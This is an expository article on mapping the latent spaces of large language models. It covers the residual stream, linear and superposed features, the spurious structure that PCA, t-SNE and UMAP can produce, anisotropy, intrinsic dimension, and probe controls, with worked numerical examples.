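# Mapping the latent space of large language models: organisation, spurious structure and patterns shared across models

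## The latent space of a language model and what it means to map it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives every word or word-piece in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In between, it computes long lists of numbers, and a list of n numbers can be treated as a point in a space of n dimensions. The model's latent space is the space these points lie in. It is called latent because it is implicit in each layer, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains; nobody writes it into the program. Strictly speaking, each layer has its own latent space, though people often talk as if there were only one.

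Mapping the space means finding out how its points are arranged, including which texts lie near each other, which directions correspond to which properties of the text, and whether things like the months of the year lie along a curve. Part of the motive is safety, because developers keep discovering abilities and faults in models long after training. A readable map of the internals might let them look for these directly instead of waiting for them to appear. However, it is very easy to find patterns in spaces with thousands of dimensions, including patterns that no model learned.

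### From text to probabilities

A language model first splits text into tokens. If each word is one token, "The capital of Peru is" becomes five tokens, though real models often split rarer words into pieces. The model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and looks up the vectors for these five. In Meta's LLaMA-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "capital" is the same whether the text is about Peru or venture funding.

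The five vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 32 of them in LLaMA-7B. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. With the normalisation steps left aside, the vector x at one position changes in block l as

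x(l+1) = x(l) + attention output + MLP output

so that at any depth it is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Halfway up the stack, the vector at "is" can hold information that came from "Peru" and "capital". Information only moves forward along the text, so the vector at "The" holds nothing about Peru at any depth.

After the last block the model turns the vector at the final position into a prediction. It has a second table, the unembedding, with a vector u for each possible next token. The dot product of u with x is that token's score, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

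P(token) = exp(u · x) / sum of exp(u′ · x) over all tokens

If the vocabulary held only "Lima", "Cusco" and "the", with scores of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

Elhage and colleagues explain that a model with no blocks could only predict each token from the one before it, for example by making "Obama" more likely after "Barack". The blocks compute everything that depends on wider context, which is why most maps cover activations (the vectors computed at some layer for some token) and not the embedding table.

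The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. If the whole space were rotated, along with every matrix that takes input from it or adds output to it, the model would behave exactly as before. A single coordinate of a residual-stream vector therefore has no guaranteed meaning, and a map has to describe things that a rotation preserves, such as distances, angles and the directions in which activations vary.

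### Which vectors go on the map

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) records vectors at six points in every block: after each of the two normalisations, at the output of the attention layer and of the MLP, and in the residual stream after each addition. For the five-word text above, that comes to 6 × 32 × 5 = 960 vectors, or nearly four million numbers. Anyone drawing a map has to choose some of these vectors, and the choice determines much of what the map can show.

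The first choices in mapping a latent space are which layer to study and where in that layer to capture activations. Ning and colleagues found that attention outputs and MLP outputs occupy separate regions across the middle blocks of both GPT-2 and LLaMA. A map of the residual stream alone could not have shown this, because the two outputs are already added together there.

In LLaMA, nearly any token gets an extremely long vector in the middle layers if it comes first in the text. A few such vectors can make the differences among all the others hard to see in a projection, so Ning and colleagues often leave out the first position or rescale all vectors to the same length. They also average over texts, which removes differences of topic and leaves the differences between positions and between layers. In GPT-2, the averaged positions form a helix, which comes from the position vectors that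 the model learns and adds to its embeddings.

A map also depends on the sample of texts. Ning and colleagues used books from before 1919, so their map cannot have a region for computer code, regardless of what the model has learned about code.

### Features as directions

The working assumption behind most maps is the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised the version in which a network represents features, meaning properties of the input, as directions in its activation space. Under this hypothesis, an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength.

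A two-dimensional example is enough to see how this works. Let the direction for "city" be (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "South America" be (−0.8, 0.6). They are at right angles and both have length 1. A text with "city" at strength 2 and "South America" at strength 1 gets the activation

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 2.2)

The dot product of (0.4, 2.2) with the "city" direction is 2, and with the "South America" direction it is 1. These are exactly the strengths of the two concepts, although neither 0.4 nor 2.2 means anything alone. Adding the "South America" direction, (−0.8, 0.6), to the activation again would strengthen that concept without changing "city". If real models work like this, a researcher can measure a concept and change it with simple arithmetic.

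The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models represent features as linear directions, is less settled than its popularity suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. The strong version, that all features are linear directions, has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, whose representations lie on a circle. The weak version, that some features are linear directions, is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that fails a test can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim can only be tested for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

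A small model trained on move records from the board game Othello shows that a probe's accuracy can depend on how the information it predicts is described. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations, were first used to predict whether a piece was black or white, and were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes on the same kind of activations reached 99% when they predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose piece it was rather than its colour.

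Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A probe can show that a feature is decodable from the activations, but not that later layers use it. The mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to the last layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has closed this gap between theory and evidence.

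### More features than dimensions

At most n directions can be at right angles to one another in n dimensions, but a model with 4,096 dimensions presumably needs far more than 4,096 features to represent the range of things people write about. The superposition hypothesis is that the model represents features as directions that are only roughly at right angles, which causes some interference between them.

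Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When the features were equally important and each was present only 5% of the time, the network kept all five, and their directions formed a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

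Superposition works as long as features that interfere with each other appear together rarely enough. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The network can then subtract 0.31 from each and set negative results to zero, which leaves only feature 1, and rescaling can restore its strength. When features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their directions add up to a vector that points exactly along feature 2, and the dot products are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. After the same subtraction, the network registers feature 2, which is absent, and loses both features that are present.

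In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) bound the number of dimensions needed to store m features when at most k are present at once. If a linear probe has to recover every feature to within a fixed error, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and nearly that many are necessary. Because this number grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. With non-linear decoding, the requirement falls to roughly k log(m/k) dimensions.

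The same analysis also shows that, contrary to a common assumption, the directions of unrelated features need not be at right angles. Suppose the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), so the angle between them is only 53 degrees. The probe (1, −0.75) still measures "cat" perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction. The probe (0, 1.25) does the same for "happy". The probe for one feature must be nearly perpendicular to the direction of the other, but the two directions can be much closer together. The angle between two feature directions therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the model can tell the features apart, and "the direction of a feature" may mean either the vector that represents the feature or the probe that measures it.

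### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

In high dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is almost always close to 0, whereas in three dimensions it is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. A construction in *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics* (2018) shows why. It uses two vectors whose n coordinates are each set to +1/√n or −1/√n by a coin toss. Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is their dot product, and each coordinate contributes +1/n or −1/n with equal chance. The sum of these n terms has mean 0 and variance n × 1/n² = 1/n, so its standard deviation is 1/√n. For n = 2,048 that is about 0.022, so roughly 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.044 and 0.044.

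Even random concepts have nearly perpendicular directions in a large model, so finding that two concept directions are almost perpendicular is not a discovery in itself. Lee and colleagues recount how reports that independent concepts have perpendicular directions became much less convincing once other researchers pointed this out.

At n = 2,048, a cosine of 0.1 is four and a half standard deviations from zero. That would be remarkable for one pair chosen in advance, but not for the best match among 100,000 random candidates, where the largest cosine is typically about 0.1. Simulations in *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023) show the same effect. As the number of random vectors grows, the average correlation between pairs hardly changes while the largest one rises. Real activations also concentrate in some directions and barely vary in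 others, so the formula for evenly spread vectors is only a starting point for comparison, and it often underestimates the cosines that arise by chance.

### Three questions, and the controls that bear on them

Anyone who reports a pattern in latent space faces three questions: whether the activations are organised beyond what the method or the sample would produce anyway, whether the model learned that organisation, and whether it recurs in separately trained models. Each question needs its own comparison, because a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

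The general tool is a null baseline, the score that a method gives when the structure it looks for is absent by construction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a famous example from 2009, when neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that a standard analysis reported brain activity related to emotion. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an early language model, with all its weights set at random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold of significance, and a probe classified reviews better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The harder cases are effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a random network.

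Shuffling the labels is the easiest control. The researcher keeps the activations, reassigns the labels at random and reruns the whole analysis. If the score hardly falls, the method could have found "structure" for any labelling of those points. Twenty shuffles are enough for a test at the 5% level, since the smallest p-value they allow is 1/21.

Random directions do the same for a claim about a particular direction. They should have the same length as that direction and, ideally, match the spread of the real activations.

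Comparing a trained model with an untrained one tests whether it learned a pattern during training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with three controls: the same models before any training, copies with weights redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of the trained weights, and copies that kept only the trained embedding and unembedding. The last control tests whether a pattern was already in the embeddings. The paper used these comparisons to evaluate sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into a long list of candidate features. In many settings, the standard quality scores were similar for trained and random models. Checkpoints saved partway through training can also show when a pattern appears.

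Researchers use synthetic data with known answers to test the method instead of the model. In the pentagon experiment, they created the features, so they could check which ones the network had kept. But synthetic data reflect their makers' assumptions, for instance that features are rare and independent, so a method that does well on them may still do badly on language.

Causal tests change an activation along the proposed structure and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Only these tests provide evidence about whether the model uses the structure, but they can still mislead. Removing a component that the model uses may change nothing because other parts of the network compensate, and inserting an artificial activation may trigger a pathway that the model does not normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which causal methods also produced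 explanations for random networks.

A hypothetical example shows how a probe can pass one control and fail another. A researcher takes 2,000 short texts, half about cooking and half about football, and averages the activations of a middle layer over each text. She trains a probe on these averages to distinguish the two topics, and it classifies new texts with 96% accuracy. When she shuffles the labels, accuracy falls to 50%, so the separation is not an accident of the sample. But when she runs the same texts through an untrained copy of the network, the probe scores 95%, almost the same as with the trained one.

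A probe can separate texts by topic even in a random network, because the network still gives every token its own vector and passes that vector up the residual stream. Texts with "oven" and "simmer" in them land in a different place from texts with "goal" and "referee", which is enough for a probe to tell them apart. Heap and colleagues found something similar. The features from their random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens and, unlike features from trained models, did not become less tied to specific tokens in deeper layers.

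The probe's score of 96% is more impressive against some baselines than others. Calibration rescales a score so that the baseline counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. The probe's calibrated score is (0.96 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.92 against shuffled labels and (0.96 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.20 against the untrained network.

To find out what training added, she would need a contrast that cannot be detected from the words alone, such as "the dog bit the man" against "the man bit the dog". If the trained model's activations separate those two sentences and the untrained copy's do not, the model has learned something about who did what to whom. The pattern could still fail a causal test if no later layer uses it.

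## Measuring and drawing the overall shape of the activations

Activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so researchers study their overall shape by projecting them into two dimensions or summarising them in a few numbers. The projections usually come from principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE or UMAP. The most common numbers are anisotropy, which measures how strongly the activations point the same way, and intrinsic dimension, which estimates the number of independent directions in which they vary around a typical point. These methods are a natural place to start because they need no labels or guesses about what the model represents, but each can suggest structure that the model did not learn.

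### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Four two-dimensional activations, (7, 5), (6, 6), (4, 2) and (3, 3), are enough to follow the calculation:

1. Centre the points by subtracting their mean, (5, 4). This leaves (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1).
2. Compute the covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, which is 2.5 for both. The other entries hold the average product of the two coordinates, which is 2.
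3. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are the directions that it stretches without turning. They are (0.71, 0.71), with a stretch factor or eigenvalue of 4.5, and (0.71, −0.71), with an eigenvalue of 0.5. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the points along that direction.
4. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of them all to get the share of variance explained. Here the first component explains 4.5 / 5 = 90% and the second explains 10%.

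To draw the points in fewer dimensions, a researcher takes the dot product of each centred point with the leading components and drops the rest. With only one component, (7, 5) and (6, 6) both get the coordinate 2.12, although they are 1.41 apart. A flat plot of a 4,096-dimensional space can hide much larger gaps in the same way. Still, no other flat projection gives a smaller error, on average, when the points are rebuilt from it. A course from SOCR, the University of Michigan's Statistics Online Computational Resource, includes the proof that the directions of greatest variance also minimise this error.

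Ning and colleagues applied PCA to GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, using the capture points and averaging described in the previous section. They used 128 texts of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 texts of 2,048 tokens for LLaMA. They name the GPT-2 model as GPT-2 Large but describe 12 blocks, the depth of the smallest GPT-2. They skipped centring so that their plots would keep the position of the origin. Without centring, the first component mostly reflects where the cloud of points is, and much less how the points vary. In the four-point example, it would point almost exactly at the mean and account for 99% of the total squared length.

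PCA works with squared distances, which is why LLaMA's long first-position vectors can dominate a plot. If 1,000 vectors have length 10 and one has length 1,000, that one vector accounts for 91% of the total squared length. Ning and colleagues found that the length of LLaMA's first-position vectors rises sharply after the first few blocks and falls again in the last ones. LLaMA adds no position vectors to its embeddings, so it must have learned a less direct way to detect that a token comes first.

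PCA also sorts its eigenvalues from largest to smallest, so even pure noise gives a declining list in which the first component appears to matter most. Parallel analysis, which the SOCR course also covers, provides a null baseline for this by running PCA on random data of the same size. The researcher keeps only the components whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random data.

### Arcs and waves from smooth change

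When points change gradually from one to the next, PCA tends to arrange them in curves, even if the change is random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked this out for a random walk, in which each point is the previous one plus a random step. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the coordinate of step t on component k is proportional to

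cos(πkt / n)

where n is the number of steps, and component k explains 6 / (π²k²) of the variance. The first three components therefore explain 61%, 15% and 7%. On a real dataset, a first component with 61% of the variance would look like a strong finding, but a random walk has no preferred direction at all.

The first component traces cos(θ) and the second traces cos(2θ). Because cos(2θ) = 2cos²(θ) − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give looping patterns called Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found that it matched these formulas very closely. They were studying the path a network's weights take during training, but the mathematics applies to any sequence of points that grows in this way.

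The residual stream is a sequence of this kind, since each layer adds its output to what is already there. In Ning and colleagues' plots, the layers of both models form an orderly progression. Such a progression would probably appear even if every layer added a random vector, so it is weak evidence alone that the layers refine a representation step by step.

A random walk is only one way to get these curves. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data*, a study of gene activity in single cells, produced them with simulated data in which the large values lie in a band along the diagonal, so that each sample overlaps only with its neighbours in the ordering. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's paper "Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis", which showed that smooth signals, or copies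 of one signal shifted in time, give oscillating components even though nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording also note that very different datasets can have the same principal components, such as a plain cloud, a set of overlapping clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

Measuring distances in the full space can reveal that a loop in a plot is false. When the second and fourth components of a random walk are plotted, the first and last steps fall on the same spot. In the full space they are the two points furthest apart, because the squared distance between two steps grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. In a real loop, such as the circle of weekdays from the previous section, the first and last points are also close together in the full space.

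The helix formed by GPT-2's position vectors is harder to interpret. Ning and colleagues averaged activations over texts and middle layers, reduced them to six components and plotted all 15 pairs. For GPT-2, every pair showed a clear wave. Training produced some structure here, because the position vectors start as independent random numbers, which would give no wave. But PCA would give sines and cosines even if training had only made the similarity of two position vectors depend on the distance between their positions. The helix may therefore show little more than that nearby positions have similar vectors.

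LLaMA encodes position by rotating vectors inside its attention layers, and its plots look different. The early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud, and the pattern disappears after the first few components. This pattern could come from the rotations, or from attention outputs becoming more alike as they average over more preceding tokens. Ning and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

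### t-SNE and UMAP

PCA is designed to preserve the overall spread of the points. t-SNE and UMAP put much less weight on overall spread and are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours.

For each pair of points, t-SNE computes a closeness p from their distance in the original space, using a bell curve. It adjusts the width of the curve around each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then places the points on a page, computes a closeness q from the distances there, and moves the points around to minimise

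sum over all pairs of p × log(p / q)

If two points are close in the original space but far apart on the page, p is large and q is small, and the pair adds a lot to the sum. A pair with a tiny p adds almost nothing wherever its points are drawn. The method therefore keeps neighbours together but only weakly constrains the rest of the map.

UMAP starts by linking each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours. The strength of each link depends on distance relative to the point's own neighbourhood. UMAP then lays out this network on the page, pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart.

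These local adjustments erase differences in density. Suppose one activation's three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3, and another's are at 10, 20 and 30. If only those neighbours count, both methods treat the two neighbourhoods as identical, so a tight cluster can look as large on the map as one ten times as wide. The distance between two clusters on the map is also unreliable when few or no links connect them. With small neighbourhoods, either method can split a continuous cloud into separate clusters.

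Ning and colleagues used UMAP to check the separation between attention outputs and MLP outputs that they had seen with PCA. They fitted the map on 100,000 randomly chosen outputs from the middle blocks and then placed 500,000 others on it. The PCA plots showed averages over texts, which reduces scatter and makes any separation look cleaner, but the UMAP plots showed individual outputs and the separation still appeared in every run. Because it appears in both models under two very different methods, it is unlikely to be an artefact of the projection. The study has no untrained control, so it can't establish whether training produced the separation. Attention and MLP layers compute their outputs differently in any network, which could separate them even without training.

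The same check revealed a failure of UMAP in some runs, where a few distant points squeezed the rest of LLaMA's activations into a small area. Ning and colleagues traced some of the outliers in one run to a full stop in a cookbook and to 137 table-drawing characters, mostly vertical bars, in another text. The full stop and the bars practically overlapped on the map, although the cosine similarity between the full stop and one of the bars was only about 0.08. They spent a full day adjusting UMAP's settings but could not eliminate the problem.

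### Anisotropy and outlier dimensions

The anisotropy of a layer is the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen tokens. Randomly oriented vectors would give an average near 0. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured it on 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and got 0.885 for the last layer of GPT-2 and 0.981 for the second-to-last layer of XLNet, another early language model. The older systems Word2Vec and GloVe, which give every word one fixed vector, scored 0.13 and 0.10.

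A high average cosine suggests that all activations lie in a narrow cone. But cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate,

cos(u, v) = sum over i of u(i) × v(i) / (|u| × |v|)

so it is possible to check where the total comes from. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97% of it. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed about 99%. That coordinate had an average value of 180 in the last layer, while the others were close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.77. If it always stayed at 180, two activations with nothing else in common would have a cosine of about 0.99. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary in principle, but training evidently leaves a few of them very unlike the rest.

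A large coordinate that never changes raises every cosine but leaves the ranking of pairs largely intact, while one that varies between tokens can determine the ranking by itself. To find out which was happening, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinates and compared the new cosines with the old ones. In BERT's second-to-last layer and GPT-2's last layer, the ranking had depended on a few coordinates. Deleting one in BERT left cosines that explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones, and deleting three in GPT-2 left cosines that explained 23%.

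Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the models' predicted probabilities changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not have the largest effect on the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT. These coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions, correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation.

The usual correction is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After this step, cosines agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, and the later layers no longer appeared to lose information about meaning. An alternative is to remove the top principal components, which has the advantage of not depending on the choice of axes. Whitening is a stronger correction that rescales the space so that the variance is equal in all directions, but it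 also amplifies directions that contain mostly noise.

If cosine similarities haven't been corrected, a reader can at least calibrate them against the average for random pairs in the same layer. For example, if two words have a cosine of 0.90 in a layer where random pairs average 0.885, their calibrated similarity is (0.90 − 0.885) / (1 − 0.885) = 0.13.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. In nine of the models, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, whereas an even spread across 768 coordinates would give each about 0.13%. On these nine, the best alternative to cosine improved the correlation with reference similarity scores by 0.055 on average, compared with 0.001 on the other ten. The alternatives that helped were measures that limit the influence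 of any single large coordinate, for example by comparing only the rank order of the coordinates. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine performed better and the alternatives lost nearly all of their advantage.

This pattern correlated more closely with the geometry of the space than with model size or training method. For example, two models with seven billion parameters each gained 0.067 and 0.004. The removal test does not cleanly prove causation, as Parupudi acknowledges, because it also deletes anything else in the dominant directions. The results concern vectors for whole sentences, so they may not carry over exactly to the activations of single tokens.

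Very large activations cause anisotropy only if the same coordinates are large for most tokens. The long vectors at the first position of a text can ruin a PCA plot, but they hardly affect the average cosine similarity because they are few and cosine similarity does not depend on length.

### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of activations is the number of coordinates needed to describe small movements within it. A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of two, although it occupies three-dimensional space.

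The two-nearest-neighbour estimator needs only two distances per point, r1 to its nearest neighbour and r2 to the next nearest:

d = N / Σ log(r2 / r1)

N is the number of points and log is the natural logarithm. The formula works because the volume within distance r of a point grows as r to the power d. In a high-dimensional space, a slightly larger radius encloses much more volume, so the second neighbour is usually only a little further away than the first. If the points are spread evenly in a d-dimensional region, log(r2 / r1) averages 1/d.

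Suppose four points have (r1, r2) values of (1.0, 1.2), (2.0, 3.0), (1.5, 2.1) and (1.0, 2.7). The logarithms of the ratios r2/r1 are 0.18, 0.41, 0.34 and 0.99, which add up to 1.92, so d = 4 / 1.92 = 2.1. This is only an illustration, since with so few points a single one can change the estimate a lot. Without the last point, d would be 3.2.

Studies of image classifiers, and later of transformers for proteins and images, found that intrinsic dimension rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports the same pattern in six language models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, using about 1,800 activations per layer. In all six, intrinsic dimension peaked roughly halfway through the network, at between 19.2 and 22.1, although the models' widths ranged from 768 to 2,048 dimensions. A second estimator gave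 higher peaks, from 23 to 30, and values between 11 and 17 in the last layer.

The rise and fall appears with both estimators, which makes it more credible than the exact numbers. Estimators of this kind tend to give values that are too low with so few points, because nearest neighbours are far apart in a high-dimensional cloud. Part of the agreement between models could arise because they all processed the same kind of text in samples of the same size. Mabrok does not report the profile for untrained networks, so it is unclear how much of it comes from learning.

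An intrinsic dimension of 20 also does not mean that a layer has only 20 features, or that it could function with only 20 dimensions. A thousand mutually perpendicular line segments have an intrinsic dimension of 1, yet no space with fewer than 1,000 dimensions can hold them without distortion. Mabrok argues from the low ratio of intrinsic to total dimension that developers could compress models substantially. That may be true, but the ratio alone does not establish it.

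Mabrok adds to the earlier measurements a theory that the activations of each layer lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, divided into regions, one for each possible next token. An activation's margin, the gap between the scores of its top two tokens, measures how close it is to a border between regions. The theory predicts that, for small ε, the share of activations with a margin below ε is proportional to ε. The data fit this well, with slopes between 0.87 and 1.12 on a log-log plot, where proportionality means a slope of 1. However, almost any continuous distribution of margins would give a similar result. If the margins have a positive, finite density near zero, the share below ε is approximately that density times ε, with or without a manifold. The fit is therefore consistent with the theory but hardly supports it over the alternatives.

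### Checking a published plot

Mabrok's paper also contains UMAP maps and spectral embeddings, which are plots based on the eigenvectors of a network of neighbouring points. Both are good for practising the checks that apply to any picture of latent space.

- Find out what each dot is. If it is an average over hundreds of texts, the plot cannot show how much individual texts differ.
- Look for a measurement in the full space to back up what the eye sees. For a claim about clusters, this could be the average distance within clusters compared with the distance between them, after standardising the activations.
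- Ask where the colours come from. Mabrok's maps show activations with large margins in the middle of clusters and those with small margins at the edges. But the margin is computed from the very activation that determines the dot's position, so neighbouring dots would tend to have similar colours in any case. Colours that come from outside the model, such as the topic of the text, make a stronger test.
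- Compare curves with the curves that smooth change produces. In all six models, Mabrok's spectral embeddings arrange the activations along a parabolic arc. For points spread along a straight line, this method gives the same cosines as PCA gives for a random walk, and hence the same parabola. The arc may reflect a real gradient, for example from confident to uncertain predictions, but its bend is no evidence that the activations themselves lie on a curve.
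- Check that the control could have exposed the artefact. Shuffling the labels does not expose a false arc, because the order of the points along it can be perfectly real. A better control is an artificial sequence that changes equally smoothly but has no other structure, such as a random walk with steps of the same size.
- For t-SNE and UMAP, look for several runs with different random seeds and neighbourhood sizes, and preferably with a fresh sample of texts. A pattern that appears in only one of them could be an accident of the layout.

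## Concepts as directions and the relations between them

PCA and the other methods in the previous section describe activations without identifying what they represent. To find a concept direction, a researcher starts with a named concept, such as politeness or the difference between birds and mammals. She collects examples with and without the concept and looks for a vector that separates them. After finding vectors for several concepts, she can test whether the angles between them reflect how the concepts are related.

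### Three ways to obtain a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. The researcher averages the activations for texts that have the concept and subtracts the average for texts that lack it.

A linear probe takes the dot product of an activation with a weight vector and predicts that the concept is present if the result exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the labels, and the weight vector then serves as the concept direction. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that a simple linear probe could pick out true statements across diverse topics and datasets.

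Contrast pairs are pairs of examples that differ only in the concept, such as the same request phrased politely and rudely. The researcher subtracts the activations within each pair and averages the results. On the same examples, this gives the same vector as the difference of means, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Using pairs balances the two groups for topic, length and anything else the members of a pair share.

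A probe can point in a very different direction from the difference of means. Suppose polite texts have an average activation of (3, 1) and rude texts (1, 0), and that within each group the two coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The difference of means is (2, 1). Dividing each coordinate of that difference by that coordinate's variance within each group gives the best linear probe, (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). The groups are 1.24 standard deviations apart along the difference of means and 2.24 along the probe.

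The probe is therefore better for detecting politeness. The difference of means is the more natural choice for making a text more polite, because adding it to the average rude activation gives the average polite one. Adding the probe vector mostly changes the second coordinate and barely reduces the larger gap in the first.

### Why a successful probe proves little

A probe can succeed because it has learned the task itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "oven" might always be class 7, then trains the probe to predict these labels and tests it on new sentences. The language model cannot have learned labels invented after it was trained, so a high score means that the probe can memorise which word goes with which label.

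Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points. Another that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points, so its result is better evidence about the model even though its accuracy is slightly lower. Hewitt and Liang found that in ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but probes on the second layer were much more selective.

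A control task is a stricter test than the shuffled labels in the first section. Shuffling labels text by text leaves no rule that carries over to new texts, so even a probe that can memorise a lot scores at chance. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same across texts, so a probe that memorises these labels can score above chance on new texts, which reveals its capacity to memorise.

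Even when a probe has high selectivity, only a causal test can show whether the model uses the information. For example, a probe could read the date of a text correctly every time even if later layers do not use the date.

### Angles that match human associations

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) uses contrast pairs to compare concept directions with human judgements. The judgements come from a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. Each word received an average of 24 ratings on each scale. The comparison covers 360 words and 32 scales.

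For each word, they ran four short prompts through a model, such as a request to define the word, and averaged the activations. For each scale, they did the same with ten pairs of antonyms and averaged the ten differences between antonyms to get a direction they call a semantic axis. They took activations from layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B.

The projections of the 360 words on each axis correlated with the human ratings, at above 0.8 for the best scales and above 0.3 for the worst. The angles between axes also matched the pattern of ratings in the survey. For example, people tended to rate beautiful words as also soft, and the axes for beauty and softness had a positive cosine.

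The axes share a lot of their variation. Their first three principal components explained more than 45% of the variance in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. For 32 random directions in the smaller model's 3,072 dimensions, the first three components would explain about 11%. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer dimensions, which raises this baseline, but even with 100 dimensions it would be only about 20%.

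Kozlowski and Boutyline then ran a causal test. They asked the model which of two antonyms it associated more with a word, and added a semantic axis, scaled to 33% of the activation's length, to the activations at that word's positions. If two axes have a cosine of 0.4, a push of length 1 along one moves the activation by 0.4 along the other. If the model's answers depend linearly on the activation's position along these axes, a push along one axis should therefore also shift its answers about the other, in proportion to the cosine.

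The side effects followed the cosines in both direction and size. For example, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" should also make the model more likely to call it "soft". The side effects were much smaller in the 70B model, but so was the effect of a push on the scale it targeted. The match between side effects and cosines makes it hard to explain the angles as an accident of how the researchers built the axes. A push that merely disrupted the model would not be expected to produce side effects in proportion to the cosine.

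### Why angles depend on the choice of inner product

At the last layer, the model's behaviour does not determine the angles between its vectors. Suppose two tokens have the unembeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the final activation is (2, 1), so the tokens' scores are 2 and 1. If the unembeddings are changed to (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the activation to (2, −1), the scores stay the same, but the angle between the unembeddings falls from 90 to 45 degrees.

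Multiplying every unembedding by any invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A leaves all the scores unchanged. Adding the same vector to every unembedding changes all the scores by the same amount, so the softmax output stays the same. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the same fact.

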